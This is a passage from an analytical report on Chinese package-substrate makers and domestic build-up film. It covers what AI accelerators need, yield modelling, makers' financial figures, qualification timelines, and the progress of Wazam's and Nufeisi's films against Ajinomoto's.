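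The chemistry is difficult too. Tiny pits left in the resin by desmear hold the copper in place, and the final etch has to clear the electroless copper out of those pits as well. Rougher resin needs a longer etch, which also removes copper from the sides of the lines. Losing 1 micrometre from each side narrows a 9-micrometre line by 22% and a 5-micrometre line by 40%. Smoother resin allows a shorter etch, but the copper grips it less firmly and may peel off when the board heats up.

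Smooth surfaces also help preserve fast signals, because high-frequency current flows near the surface of a conductor. At 56 gigahertz, the main frequency in a link carrying 224 gigabits per second, the current flows in roughly the outer 0.3 micrometres of the copper. Bumps and pits of similar size lengthen its path and weaken the signal. Among mainland makers, Fastprint is testing low-roughness treatments and qualifying materials for 224-gigabit links across its circuit-board and substrate business. Leading has developed a copper treatment that removes less metal from fine lines.

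A substrate maker can't solve the adhesion problem with better machines alone, because the resin has to bond well to copper while staying smooth. Narrower lines therefore depend partly on the film supplier, whereas the substrate maker has more direct control over alignment.

### What accelerators need

Palliser's figures for Nvidia's chips leave out Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Jinyuan Securities (金元证券, 2025) says Rubin and Blackwell both use TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging, which has a resin interposer with small silicon bridges. Both also have two large compute dies, so their substrates may well be similar in size. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia announced with four compute dies, needs nearly twice the area.

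There are no reliable figures for the size or layer count of the substrates under Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 series or Cambricon's accelerators, but Nvidia's chips are a rough guide. The 910C combines two compute dies in one package, so its substrate should be closer in size to Blackwell's than to Hopper's. A Chinese accelerator with a single large die and a few memory stacks could use a substrate like Hopper's, which has 12 layers. On this estimate, current Chinese accelerators need substrates with about 12 to 14 layers and bodies of 55 to 80 millimetres.

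The estimate could be too low if a chip's packaging is less advanced than Nvidia's. Blackwell's two dies exchange data without using the substrate. Without a shared interposer or silicon bridge, that data would run through the substrate's wiring, and the designer would need finer lines, more layers or a slower connection between the dies.

Substrate requirements will probably also grow faster in China than elsewhere. Chinese designers have limited access to the most advanced chip production, and Liao argues in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that this makes them more dependent on combining several dies and memory stacks in a package. If a designer needs four dies to match the performance of a foreign rival's two, the substrate has to grow towards the size of Rubin Ultra's. Chinese accelerators could then need some of the largest substrates in the world, even while their dies remain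 a generation or more behind.

### Who supplies the Chinese accelerators

The makers of the substrates for the Ascend 910C, the Ascend 950 series and Cambricon's chips are not publicly known, partly because OSATs often buy the substrates. Liao names several Chinese packaging companies that are expanding into AI work, including JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and SJ Semiconductor. Liao also lists advanced substrates among China's remaining gaps, but does not name the substrate suppliers.

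Qunce and Leading are the most plausible mainland candidates, because Qunce's customers are mostly in the mainland and Leading's AI sales are growing. Leading's second-largest customer, a mainland OSAT listed in Shenzhen, could be Tongfu or Huatian. Tongfu has long packaged processors for AMD, so an order from a Chinese OSAT may not be for a Chinese chip.

Shennan's 22 layers would be enough for a Blackwell-type accelerator, but the company has not given a body size for substrates with that many layers. SMM attributes the high use of Shennan's substrate factories to demand for memory and processor substrates, and does not mention accelerators. Huawei reportedly aims to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950-series chips in 2026. Fastprint can hardly be a main supplier yet, because it still makes FCBGA substrates in small batches and could have supplied them for few of those chips.

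Chinese designers may also be buying substrates from factories in Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. The mainland makers' specifications show that local supply is technically possible, but not how much of it the designers use.

### Two ways to measure the lag

Mainland substrates lag the world's best less in layer count than in size. Leading's 24 to 26 layers and Shennan's 22 exceed the 18 that Rubin Ultra needs. Leading says it makes substrates of 100 by 100 millimetres in volume, which is comfortably large enough for Blackwell but 14% short of Rubin Ultra's area. Its range extends to 120 millimetres, but it is less clear what it can make in volume at that size, and its 138-millimetre substrate is still in development. The best mainland maker is therefore roughly one Nvidia generation behind on size.

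That lag is a minimum, because Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics may be able to make more advanced substrates than Nvidia currently asks for. The lag in line width is harder to judge without the dimensions of the lines in Nvidia's substrates to compare with Leading's 9/12 μm. Leading's work on 8/8 μm suggests only that it expects customers to want finer lines.

Mainland substrates do not clearly fall short of the layer count or size that Chinese accelerators probably need today. A substrate like Blackwell's, for a two-die chip, would be well within Leading's stated limits. Among the Chinese-owned makers, Shennan produces substrates with enough layers in volume but has not shown that it can make them large enough. Fastprint claims both the layer count and the size, though so far only in small batches.

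The second comparison is better for judging whether foreign governments could hold back Chinese accelerators by withholding substrates. A Chinese designer that loses access to foreign suppliers needs a factory that can make the substrate for the designer's own chip, even if that factory could not win an order for Rubin Ultra. The comparison with the world's best substrates matters more for mainland makers' chances of selling to Nvidia or AMD, and it will become more important to Chinese designers as they put more dies into each package.

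## What do the available figures say about yield?

Leading's accounts contain indirect evidence that its Shenzhen factory wastes less work than when it opened. They do not show what share of its largest substrates pass inspection, which could be far below the factory's average. Yield affects both what a substrate costs and how many a factory can deliver, so a maker whose specifications match an accelerator's needs may still be unable to supply many substrates.

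### How yield falls with layers and area

Suppose a substrate survives each build-up pass with probability p, and a fault in one pass doesn't make a fault in another more likely. The chance of surviving two passes is then p × p, and after n passes

yield = pⁿ

With a two-layer core, nine passes make a 20-layer substrate and 13 make a 28-layer one.

| Chance of surviving one pass | Yield after 9 passes | Yield after 13 passes |
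|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 88% |
| 98% | 83% | 77% |
| 95% | 63% | 51% |

The four additional passes lower overall yield by less than four percentage points if each pass yields 99%, but by about 12 points if each yields 95%. Extra layers therefore reduce yield much more at a factory with a mediocre process.

The chance of surviving a pass also depends on size, because a larger substrate has more room for a fatal defect, such as a speck of dust that joins two copper lines. Let D be the average number of fatal defects per unit area that one pass creates, counting both faces, and let A be the area of the substrate. After n passes, the average substrate has D × A × n fatal defects. If they fall at random, the share of substrates with none is

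yield = exp(−D·A·n)

This agrees with the earlier formula if p = exp(−D·A). Doubling the area doubles the exponent, which squares the yield. A factory that gets 90% on one substrate would get 81% on another twice as large with the same number of layers, and one that gets 60% would get 36%.

The next table applies the formula to Palliser's chip sizes and to the 100-millimetre, 24-layer substrate that Leading says it can produce in volume. It assumes two-layer cores and the same D for every product in a factory. The last two columns compare a factory that yields 98% on PC substrates with one that yields 95%.

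| Substrate | Area (cm²) | Passes | Yield, factory at 98% on PC substrates | Yield, factory at 95% on PC substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 15.9 | 4 | 98% | 95% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 30.3 | 5 | 95% | 89% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 60.0 | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 116.3 | 8 | 74% | 47% |
| Leading, 100 mm, 24 layers | 100.0 | 11 | 71% | 41% |

The two factories' yields differ by three percentage points on PC substrates and by 27 on Rubin Ultra's. The defect densities behind these gaps are very low. The better factory creates about three fatal defects per square metre in each pass, or less than one per working panel, and the other creates about eight, or two per panel.

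These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real factory. Real defects tend to cluster, and ten specks of dust on one substrate ruin only that one, so yields may fall less steeply with area than the table shows. But warpage and misalignment get worse with size and with each added layer, and smaller specks can ruin a substrate with finer lines. D is therefore likely to be higher on the most demanding products.

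A factory can't remove a single bad substrate from the middle of a panel either. If one of 36 fails in the second pass, the factory keeps adding film and copper to it along with its neighbours and discards it only after sawing.

### Yields and other quality figures from the makers

The FCBGA yields that Fastprint quoted to investors in May 2026 were higher than those in the earlier Gelonghui notice. The increase is a sign of progress, but on very small volumes. According to a news item on the trading platform Moomoo, Fastprint said in December 2024 that it had passed several customers' certification and begun small-batch production, but was using little of its capacity.

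Small batches can give a misleadingly high yield because engineers can watch each panel and use the best machine for every step, which they can't do in a busy factory. They can also give a misleadingly low yield, because every new design brings its own faults and a factory that mainly makes samples is always working on new designs.

Comparing yields between makers requires knowing the size and layer count of the substrates, and whether the percentage covers the whole process or only part of it. For example, a yield of 85% means 98.2% per pass on a substrate that takes nine passes, but only 96.8% on one that takes five. Size matters even more. If a factory gets 85% on a 60-millimetre square substrate, the area formula gives 52% for a 120-millimetre square with the same number of layers. An average for "high-layer-count" substrates could include both sizes.

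Leading quotes a different measure of quality for its automotive FCBGA substrates, a process capability index (Cpk) above 1.67. The index compares the variation in a measurement, such as the width of a line, with the range the customer allows:

Cpk = distance from the average to the nearest limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

An index value of 1.67 puts the nearest limit five standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about three in ten million fall outside that limit. This is very good, but the index doesn't measure yield. If each via on a substrate with 100,000 vias had the same failure rate, about 3% of substrates would still have at least one via outside the limit. The index also doesn't cover random faults, such as those caused by dust.

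Products returned to Leading fell from 2.0% of its revenue in 2023 to 1.3% in 2024, 0.8% in 2025 and 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026. The company accepts returns only for design defects and quality problems. The percentages cover all its substrates, and customers may yet return some of those sold in early 2026. A maker with a poor yield can also have a low return rate if it inspects strictly and scraps more faulty substrates before shipping.

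### Panels built and panels sold

Comparing Leading's build-up output with its sales gave a rough layer count, and it also gives a rough idea of scrap. This again assumes that Leading counts a panel each time it goes through build-up. If the company counted each panel only once, it would be discarding about five out of six, which is hard to reconcile with the gross profit it made on FCBGA substrates in early 2026.

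| Period | Build-up output (panels) | Panels sold | Output per panel sold | Average price per panel (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 116,000 | 12,706 | 9.1 | 10,089 |
| 2024 | 446,000 | 68,314 | 6.5 | 7,881 |
| 2025 | 727,000 | 123,315 | 5.9 | 7,839 |
| January–March 2026 | 280,000 | 47,233 | 5.9 | 7,866 |

Output per panel sold depends on both layer count and scrap, because a scrapped panel takes up build-up passes without adding to sales:

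output per panel sold = average passes per panel started ÷ share of started panels sold

If every panel had gone through five passes, the share sold would have been 55% in 2023, 77% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. With four passes, the shares would have been 44%, 61% and 68%. The true shares were lower if the factory pulled failed panels out early, because the same number of wasted passes would then represent more panels. If failed panels left the line halfway through on average, the five-pass share for 2025 would drop from 85% to 74%.

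The fall in output per panel sold looks encouraging because it happened while Leading's sales were shifting towards AI chips. AI and high-performance computing rose from about 21% of its FCBGA revenue in 2023 to 74% in 2025. If the new substrates had more layers than the old ones, output per panel sold should have risen unless the factory was scrapping fewer panels.

But the products that AI substrates replaced may have been just as complex. Network equipment's share of FCBGA revenue fell from more than 60% in 2023 to 16% in 2024. Leading's substrates for network equipment have up to 20 layers and measure up to 110 millimetres across, so the average layer count could have fallen as AI sales grew. The average price per panel fell by 22% in 2024, not much less than the 28% fall in output per panel sold, which would fit a move to simpler substrates.

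Product mix is a less convincing explanation for 2025, when the ratio fell by another 10% but the price barely changed. Timing could account for part of that decline. A growing factory builds some panels this year that it will sell next year, which raises the ratio, and Leading's output grew much faster in 2024 than in 2025. If we assume that a panel typically sold two months after build-up, correcting for growth would lower the ratio to about 5.6 in 2024 and 5.3 in 2025, removing about half of the fall.

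At Leading's Qinhuangdao plants, where each panel should count only once, output per panel sold was 1.27 in 2023, 1.12 in 2024, 1.17 in 2025 and 1.25 in early 2026. It fell by 12% in one year and then rose again, so a 10% fall in Shenzhen is within the normal range. The larger fall in 2024 probably does include a real reduction in scrap, because Leading had only just started volume production and a new line usually wastes many panels on trials and adjustments.

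The ratio may also miss a lot of scrap. If Leading counts a panel as sold when it ships any good substrates from it, the ratio leaves out the faulty ones on that panel. The ratio does include them if Leading calculates the number of panels sold by dividing the substrates sold by the number that fit on a panel.

Even on that more informative definition, a good average yield would not guarantee a good yield on accelerators. If Leading got 85% on substrates like Hopper's, the area formula would give 68% for Blackwell's and 37% for Rubin Ultra's at the same defect density.

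### Capacity use and gross margins

Leading's Shenzhen factory used 14% of its installed build-up capacity in 2023, 42% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and 93% in the first quarter of 2026. Output that quarter was only a third of what the plant could make once fully equipped. Leading expects to finish installing the equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026.

High capacity utilization doesn't show that yields are high, because a panel takes the same machine time whether or not the factory later scraps it. But yield matters more at full capacity, because the factory can no longer make up for scrap by starting more panels and so loses sales.

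Gross margins also reflect yield, among other factors. The costs in the table are Leading's FCBGA cost of sales divided by panels sold and by build-up output.

| Period | FCBGA gross margin | Cost per panel sold (RMB) | Cost per panel of build-up output (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −319% | 42,300 | 4,630 |
| 2024 | −27% | 9,980 | 1,530 |
| 2025 | −8% | 8,440 | 1,430 |
| January–March 2026 | +7.5% | 7,280 | 1,230 |

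Between 2023 and 2025 the cost per panel sold fell by four fifths, mostly because the same expensive factory processed more panels, which cut the cost of each build-up pass by more than two thirds. The fall in output per panel sold contributed less.

Leading made its first gross profit in early 2026. The cost of each pass fell by 14%, while the number of passes per panel sold did not change. Leading attributes the better margin mainly to higher capacity use, so the profit is not proof of a jump in yield.

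At such a thin margin, however, small changes in yield have a large effect on profit. Leading would have made no gross profit on FCBGA that quarter if the same panels had yielded 7.5% fewer good substrates. If they had yielded 10% more, its gross margin would have been about 16%, provided customers bought the extra substrates at the same price.

Qunce, Unimicron's mainland subsidiary, is much more profitable. Its gross margin on all substrates was 33% in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, calculated from the revenue and gross profit in the *Accountants' Report* in its listing application. FCBGA substrates brought in 54% of its revenue in 2025. If its other products had earned a 36% margin that year, as Leading's smartphone-type substrates did in early 2026, Qunce's FCBGA margin would have been about 27%.

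Better yields may explain part of Qunce's lead over Leading. Qunce started volume production of FCBGA substrates four years earlier and can draw on Unimicron's experience. But it also had steadier sales to spread its costs over, and it may sell different products at different prices.

The fall in Qunce's margin in 2025 shows why these figures should be read with caution. Part of the fall may come from substrates that Qunce buys from Unimicron's other companies and resells. Qunce bought RMB209 million of these in 2024 and RMB333 million in 2025, according to the application's chapter *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*. Even if Qunce resold them at cost, removing them from the accounts would leave a fall of about six percentage points. Qunce's average FCBGA price also fell by about 14% in 2025, which could have reduced the margin without any change in yield.

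A Chinese accelerator designer with no foreign supplier could bear the cost of a poor yield. At Leading's average price per panel, a Blackwell-size substrate costs about RMB220. Accelerator panels probably sell for more, but even at five times that price and a 50% yield, each good substrate would cost about RMB2,200, or roughly $300. That is no more than about 1% of Palliser's estimate of a Blackwell chip's price. The designer's bigger problem would be getting enough substrates, because a factory with a 50% yield needs nearly twice as much build-up capacity as one with a 90% yield to deliver the same number.

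### Why qualification takes years

Before placing volume orders, a customer wants to know that a maker can produce the same substrate repeatedly. Frost & Sullivan estimates that substrates under high-performance processors take two to four years to go from sample development and performance testing through small-batch trials to stable mass production. The figure for package substrates in general is about two years.

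Leading first works out with the customer what the product needs and whether Leading can make it. It then designs the substrate and develops the process, and the customer tests samples for reliability. If the samples fail, Leading changes the design or the process. Once they pass, it runs pilot production to check that the factory can repeat the result and to settle the quality controls for volume production.

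Customers are cautious because once an OSAT has soldered an accelerator's compute dies and memory to a substrate, a fault in the substrate can waste the whole package. They therefore care most about faults that the substrate maker's inspection misses. To find them, engineers typically heat and cool finished packages hundreds of times and keep others in hot, humid air, then look for cracked vias and peeling copper.

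Testing a few samples can't rule out a rare fault. If 300 substrates pass without a failure, the customer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 substrates, all of which pass. This is one reason qualification includes trial production as well as sample testing.

Even a factory with an established parent needs the final customers to validate its substrates. In 2023 Leading sold RMB279 million of substrates, nearly a quarter of its revenue, to its parent Zhen Ding for resale, only because it had not yet completed that validation. It stopped later that year, once it had. Qunce Technology began volume production of FCBGA substrates five years before a customer certified its large ones. A customer may also require new tests when a qualified maker changes an important material, such as the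 film.

### Learning at low volume

Makers improve yields by finding out why substrates fail, changing the process and checking whether fewer fail afterwards. Each of these steps is slower at low volume. For example, to test whether a new plating recipe has reduced failures from 10% to 8%, engineers would need about 3,200 substrates each from the old and new recipes by the usual statistical standards. At 36 to a panel, that is nearly 180 panels in total, and more in practice because substrates on the same panel tend to share faults.

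Leading sold about 3,600 FCBGA panels a week in early 2026, so a test of 180 panels would take up a small part of one week's production. An investor's figure for the 2025 revenue of Fastprint's Guangzhou subsidiary is equivalent to only about 3,400 panels for the whole year, fewer than Leading now sells in a week. At that rate, the same test would take up almost three weeks of Fastprint's production, even if every customer wanted the same substrate.

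High layer counts slow learning further. A fault in an early pass may not show up until electrical testing, after the panel has gone through all the remaining passes. By then, the factory may have made many more panels with the same fault.

New makers can get stuck at this stage because customers hold back volume orders until production is stable, and the maker needs those orders to stabilize it. In December 2024 Fastprint said its progress depended mainly on market demand and on how quickly customers introduced their orders. Its low sales therefore don't prove that its yields are poor, but they limit how fast it can improve them.

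Until a new maker's yields improve, the maker or its customers have to cover the cost of learning. Leading made gross losses of RMB627 million on FCBGA substrates from 2023 to 2025, partly because its factory was new and most of its capacity was unused. Chinese accelerator designers could help a new maker improve faster by placing volume orders before its yields are good and paying for the scrap, but they have little reason to do so while they can still buy from a qualified maker.

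## How close are Chinese films to replacing Ajinomoto's?

Chinese companies make build-up film and sell small quantities of it, but the clearest commercial use so far is in phone camera motors. The best-documented Chinese film comes from Zhejiang Wazam New Materials (华正新材), and mainland substrate makers were still testing it in September 2026. There is no public evidence that anyone ships accelerators on substrates insulated with a Chinese film.

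### What the film contains

Build-up film reaches the substrate factory as a layer of resin between a PET plastic carrier and a thin protective cover, according to Shenwan Hongyuan's *护航国产算力，锐利涨价品种* (2026), a broker's note that recommends buying Wazam's shares. The factory peels off the cover, presses the resin onto the panel and removes the carrier. Only the resin, typically 15 to 40 micrometres thick, stays in the substrate.

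To make the film, the supplier mixes epoxy resin, a hardener and silica powder in a solvent, spreads the liquid on the carrier and dries it in an oven. The oven has to drive off the solvent without fully curing the resin, because the film must still melt when the substrate maker laminates it. Any remaining solvent can form bubbles later.

The epoxy molecules have reactive ends, and the hardener links them into a rigid network that no longer melts. With an ordinary phenolic hardener, this reaction leaves many hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) in the network. These groups attract water and absorb part of any fast signal. Hardeners called active esters leave far fewer of them. The silica is in the form of glassy spheres, mostly less than a micrometre across, which barely expand when heated. Film makers also add small amounts of tougher polymers so the sheet can bend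 without cracking.

### What a substitute has to match

A rival could match most of the numbers on an Ajinomoto data sheet one at a time, but matching them together is difficult because a change that improves one property usually makes another worse. Ajinomoto's published values for three of its grades are approximately as follows.

| Property | GX-13 | GX-T31 | GZ-41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion (parts per million per °C) | 46 | 23 | 20 |
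| Dielectric constant | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Loss tangent | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.0074 |
| Stiffness (GPa) | 4.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Stretch at breaking point | 5.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Water uptake by weight | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The expansion values are for 25 to 150°C, and the electrical values are for 5.8 gigahertz. GX-13 is the oldest of the three grades, and Ajinomoto has since released films with still lower losses.

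Silica is the main means of reducing expansion. Cured epoxy expands by about 65 parts per million per degree and silica by about 0.5. If the two simply averaged out by volume, the film would follow

expansion = 65 × (1 − silica share) + 0.5 × silica share

By that formula, GZ-41 would need about 70% silica to reach its value of 20. The real share is somewhat lower, because the stiff silica limits how much the resin around it expands. The aim is to get close to copper's value of 17. When a substrate cools by 100 degrees, GX-13 shrinks 0.29% more than the copper beside it, and GZ-41 only 0.03% more. The smaller mismatch puts less strain on the vias and bends the substrate less.

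However, a film packed with silica is brittle, as the falling stretch values show. It also flows poorly, but during lamination it has to fill gaps about 10 micrometres wide and leave a flat surface on top. It traps air if it is too stiff, and if it is too runny it thins out over the lines and insulates them unevenly.

The two electrical properties determine how quickly and how well a signal travels. A higher dielectric constant slows the signal, and the loss tangent measures how much of its energy the material turns into heat. For a line surrounded by film, the loss in the insulation is

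loss in decibels per centimetre ≈ 0.91 × frequency in gigahertz × √(dielectric constant) × loss tangent

For a 224-gigabit link, which runs at 56 gigahertz, this gives a loss of 1.7 decibels per centimetre for GX-13 and 0.7 for GZ-41. After 4 centimetres, about 21% of the signal's power would be left with GX-13 and 53% with GZ-41. The true losses are higher, because the loss tangent tends to rise with frequency and the copper also adds loss. A film that works well under a PC processor can therefore lose too much signal for an accelerator's fastest links.

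Changing the hardener reduces the loss but weakens the resin's bond to copper, because the hydroxyl groups that absorb signals and water also help the resin bond. With fewer of them, the film relies more on the pits that desmear leaves in its surface to hold the copper. Many of those pits form where the bath loosens a silica sphere and it drops out. Smaller spheres leave shallower pits, and the smoother surface suits fine lines, but halving the spheres' diameter doubles the total surface area of the same volume of silica, which thickens the resin again.

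Silica also makes the film harder to drill with a laser. It vaporises less easily than resin, so a heavily filled film needs more energy per hole, which can widen the hole or damage the copper beneath. Occasional large grains are a worse problem, because a 5-micrometre grain would fill more than half of an 8-micrometre gap between two lines, and current can leak along the boundary between grain and resin. The supplier therefore has to keep out almost all coarse grains, however small the average grain size.

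Water in the film raises electrical losses and turns to steam during soldering, which can cause blisters. Over months of operation, it also helps copper ions move through the resin from one line to the next until they form a short circuit.

### Why a new film means a new qualification

A substrate maker tunes its production line to the film it uses. The lamination temperature depends on how the resin melts, the laser settings depend on the silica in the film, and the time in the desmear bath depends on how quickly the chemicals attack the film's surface. Makers also scale the wiring patterns to allow for the panel's shrinkage, which depends on the film.

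Once the substrate maker has found new settings, it has to rebuild the customer's actual product, because a film that keeps a small 10-layer substrate flat may bend a large 20-layer one. The OSAT then mounts chips on the new substrates and repeats the reliability tests. At one cycle an hour, 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling take six weeks, and after a failure the film maker can have to change its recipe.

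Frost & Sullivan estimates that qualifying a substrate for a high-performance processor takes two to four years. Changing the film at a factory the customer already trusts should take less time, because the customer does not have to assess the whole factory again. A new film supplier must still prove that its film is consistent from batch to batch, which takes time however good the samples are.

In normal times, the customer has little to gain from switching to a new film. The film in a Blackwell chip costs less than $40 by Palliser's estimate. Even if the new film were free, one additional failed $30,000 package in every 750 would cancel the saving. Ruling out such a small increase with 95% confidence would require testing about 2,250 packages with no failures caused by the film.

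The substrate maker has a stronger reason to switch. Shenwan Hongyuan cites a trade article that puts the film at about 30% of a substrate's raw-material cost. But the substrate maker would keep the saving while the chip designer would bear most of the risk, so a low-cost film is most likely to win its first orders in substrates for cheap chips.

A factory that cannot get enough of Ajinomoto's film will test alternatives it would otherwise have ignored. 中财网's *AI驱动ABF供需紧平衡 国产替代迎重大机遇* (2026), a news item based on brokers' research, puts delivery times for the film at more than six months. The shortage gets Chinese films tested sooner, but it doesn't make the tests much shorter.

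### Wazam's film

Wazam mainly makes copper-clad laminate, the copper-faced sheet of resin and glass cloth used to make circuit boards and substrate cores. It ranked eleventh in the world in 2024, with about 2.8% of the market. In 2022 it began developing a build-up film, named CBF (Creative Build-up Film), with a materials research institute in Shenzhen. The two set up a joint company, which Wazam now owns outright. Wazam has built a development centre and a production line for the film near Qingshan Lake in Hangzhou.

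Wazam said in its 2025 interim report, as summarised by Shenwan Hongyuan, that it had a range of CBF products for computing chips and other uses, and that the main domestic substrate makers were validating them. To validate a film, a substrate maker builds test pieces with it and checks them, usually before buying any in quantity. The broker adds that the Hangzhou plant can deliver batch orders, which does not mean that anyone has placed such orders.

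The film was at the same stage more than a year later. On 2 September, 中财网's *AI算力爆发加速ABF膜国产替代 华正新材验证进展超预期* (2026) reported that CBF was in validation at the main domestic substrate makers, and 中财网's *华正新材CCL量价齐升 AI驱动高端化突破* (2026) reported the same on 16 September. A year in validation is normal for a new film, but it is unclear why the earlier headline described Wazam's progress as better than expected.

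The next report, 中财网's *AI封装升级引爆ABF膜需求 国产替代窗口已至* (2026), is more favourable. It said on 24 November that CBF had entered small-batch supply. A substrate maker may have approved the film in the intervening weeks, but it is at least as likely that the report counted a related product, CBF-RCC, which Wazam was already delivering in small batches in September. These reports summarise research by unnamed brokers, and their wording is too loose to show which explanation is right.

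It is also not known which substrate makers are testing the film. Shennan and Fastprint are obvious candidates because they are Chinese-owned and have an interest in domestic supply, but the foreign-owned factories could be testing it too.

Wazam has published little about how the film performs. In its annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要* (华正新材, 2026), the company praises CBF's electrical properties, expansion, copper adhesion and insulation but gives no values. Its description is therefore not enough to tell whether CBF is closer to GX-13 or GZ-41. The difference matters because Ajinomoto has long since improved on GX-13.

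### How much film Wazam could be selling

The annual report summary describes CBF as a recent focus of research and development. Wazam's list of materials that are gradually reaching stable production and delivery includes its BT materials for chip packages but not CBF.

The accounts also imply a rough upper limit on CBF sales. Laminates brought in 77.2% of Wazam's revenue in 2025, composites 12.5% and heat-conducting materials 6.7%, according to Shenwan Hongyuan. Subtracting these from the RMB4,265 million that Wazam earned from its main business leaves about RMB53 million, which has to include the aluminium-plastic film it sells for lithium batteries as well as any CBF.

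The market-research firm QYResearch, cited by Shenwan Hongyuan, estimates the world market for build-up film at $514 million in 2025, or roughly RMB3.6 billion. Wazam's share was therefore at most about 1.5%, and probably far lower once battery film is excluded. Its share could be above 1.5% if Wazam records some CBF sales under laminates, but there is no sign that it does.

Wazam grew quickly in the first half of 2026 for reasons other than film sales. Its revenue rose 41% to RMB2.96 billion and its net profit quadrupled to RMB173 million. 金融界's *华正新材：上半年净利润同比增长305% 覆铜板售价和销量上升* (2026), a news report on the interim results, attributes the higher revenue to laminate prices and volumes and mentions no film sales. 中财网 reports that the average laminate price rose 32.7%. If laminates made up the same share of revenue in the first half of 2025 as in the whole year, the price rise alone added about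 RMB530 million of the RMB865 million increase in revenue.

The company's spending plans support this. Wazam (华正新材) plans to raise up to RMB1.2 billion in a share sale, according to its July prospectus, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2026). It would spend RMB1 billion on a laminate plant in Zhuhai that will make 12 million sheets a year, and use the other RMB200 million for working capital. The prospectus lists CBF among the products Wazam will keep developing, but its table of production and sales covers only laminates and heat-conducting materials.

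Wazam may still have confidence in the film. Laminates are in short supply and bring in money now, and the Hangzhou line may be large enough until customers approve CBF. But if Wazam expected large film orders within a year or two, it would probably want to tell investors how it planned to fill them.

Even Shenwan Hongyuan, the broker that recommends Wazam's shares, does not seem to expect large sales of CBF soon. It calls CBF and the BT materials a "growth option". Multiplying its forecasts of laminate prices and volumes gives laminate revenue of about RMB7.8 billion in 2028, out of a total of RMB9.1 billion. Revenue from everything else Wazam sells would grow from about RMB1.0 billion in 2025 to RMB1.2 billion in 2028. Even if CBF accounted for that entire increase, it would have less than 5% of the world market by value, assuming the market grows as QYResearch expects.

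### From camera motors to accelerators

Wazam's prospectus lists three intended uses for CBF: processors such as CPUs and GPUs, voice-coil motors, and power-management chips. A voice-coil motor focuses a phone camera by moving its lens, and a power-management chip distributes power inside a device. Of these uses, only voice-coil motors have reported deliveries, and those were of CBF-RCC.

RCC (resin-coated copper) film arrives with copper foil already attached, and the customer forms the wiring from that foil or builds on top of it. The film maker can therefore bond the resin to the copper in its own factory, using foil with a surface that suits the resin. With ordinary build-up film, the substrate maker has to create that bond by plating, so success with CBF-RCC is only weak evidence that CBF will succeed.

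A camera motor also needs very little film. If its substrate is 5 millimetres square and has two layers of film, it uses 50 square millimetres in total. A Blackwell substrate with a two-layer core has 12 film layers and uses about 72,000 square millimetres, or about 1,400 times as much. If the film had one fatal flaw per square metre, scattered at random, the losses would be as follows.

| Product | Film in one substrate (mm²) | Substrates spoiled by the film |
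|---|---|---|
| Camera motor, 5 mm square | 50 | 0.005% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 72,000 | 7% |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 186,000 | 17% |

The maker of the camera part would never notice a problem with such a film, but an accelerator substrate maker would probably reject it. The camera part is also too small to warp much and carries slow signals, so high thermal expansion and high signal loss do little harm.

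Small orders still help a film maker because they pay for regular production, which is how it learns to make consistent batches. But volume use in any FCBGA substrate, even a modest one for a PC or a network switch, would be the step that matters for accelerators. No Chinese film maker is known to have achieved it.

Optical modules, which connect servers by light, may offer an intermediate step between camera motors and accelerators. 中财网 reports small-batch deliveries of copper-backed film for modules that carry 1.6 terabits per second, but does not name the supplier. These modules need low losses at high speed, so they test the resin's electrical properties in a way that camera motors don't. However, their boards are far smaller than an accelerator's substrate.

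### Nufeisi and the other Chinese programmes

The newest serious entrant is Shenzhen Nufeisi New Materials, whose film is called NBF. Its backer is Lianhua, a Shanghai-listed company best known for monosodium glutamate, the seasoning Ajinomoto also built its business on. In July 2026 the website 中财网 said Lianhua held a stake in Nufeisi, and in September it said Lianhua controlled the company. Either Lianhua bought more shares over the summer or one of the reports is wrong.

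Nufeisi's NBF project has a planned capacity of 6.5 million square metres a year, though its film had only reached small-batch supply by November. World demand in 2024 was 14.2 million square metres, according to the research that 中财网 summarises, so the plant could have met 46% of it. Leading, the third-largest FCBGA maker on the mainland, used about 380,000 square metres in 2025, assuming each panel in its build-up output went through lamination once and took film on both faces. Nufeisi would need about 17 customers of that size to use the plant's full capacity.

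The same research projects demand of 41.2 million square metres in 2028, which would make room for a plant like Nufeisi's. But a supplier without approved products can't benefit from that demand. Capacity is also the easy part of the film business. A machine that coats a strip one metre wide at 10 metres a minute makes 600 square metres an hour, or 3.6 million in 6,000 hours, so two would be enough for the whole project.

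Nufeisi reportedly supplies leading makers of substrates and circuit boards, though none has been named. 中财网 says Wazam is ahead of its peers in validation and Nufeisi has an early lead in commercial production. Both could be true if Nufeisi has sold more film for undemanding uses while Wazam has gone further in testing for substrates. Brokers would also be likely to make these competing claims if each favoured a different company's shares.

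Shengyi Technology may be the strongest company in the field. It is the leading mainland laminate maker, and its 2025 revenue of RMB28.4 billion was more than six times Wazam's. It has the money and the customers to support a long qualification. Shenwan Hongyuan lists it among companies trying to enter the market or already making small amounts of film. According to the July item, Shengyi's packaging materials have reached an internationally leading level, but these include laminates for substrate cores, so the claim is not evidence about its film.

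The broker's list also includes Tianhe Defense, a military-electronics company, and two specialist material makers, Wuhan Sanxuan and Guangdong Yipasi (伊帕思). The broker does not say which of them are selling film and which are only developing it. Hongchang Electronics, an epoxy-resin maker, agreed in 2023 to develop a film with WaferChem of Taiwan. Hongchang can contribute resin but depends on its Taiwanese partner for experience with the film.

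| Film maker | Latest reported stage | Capacity | Reported customers or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
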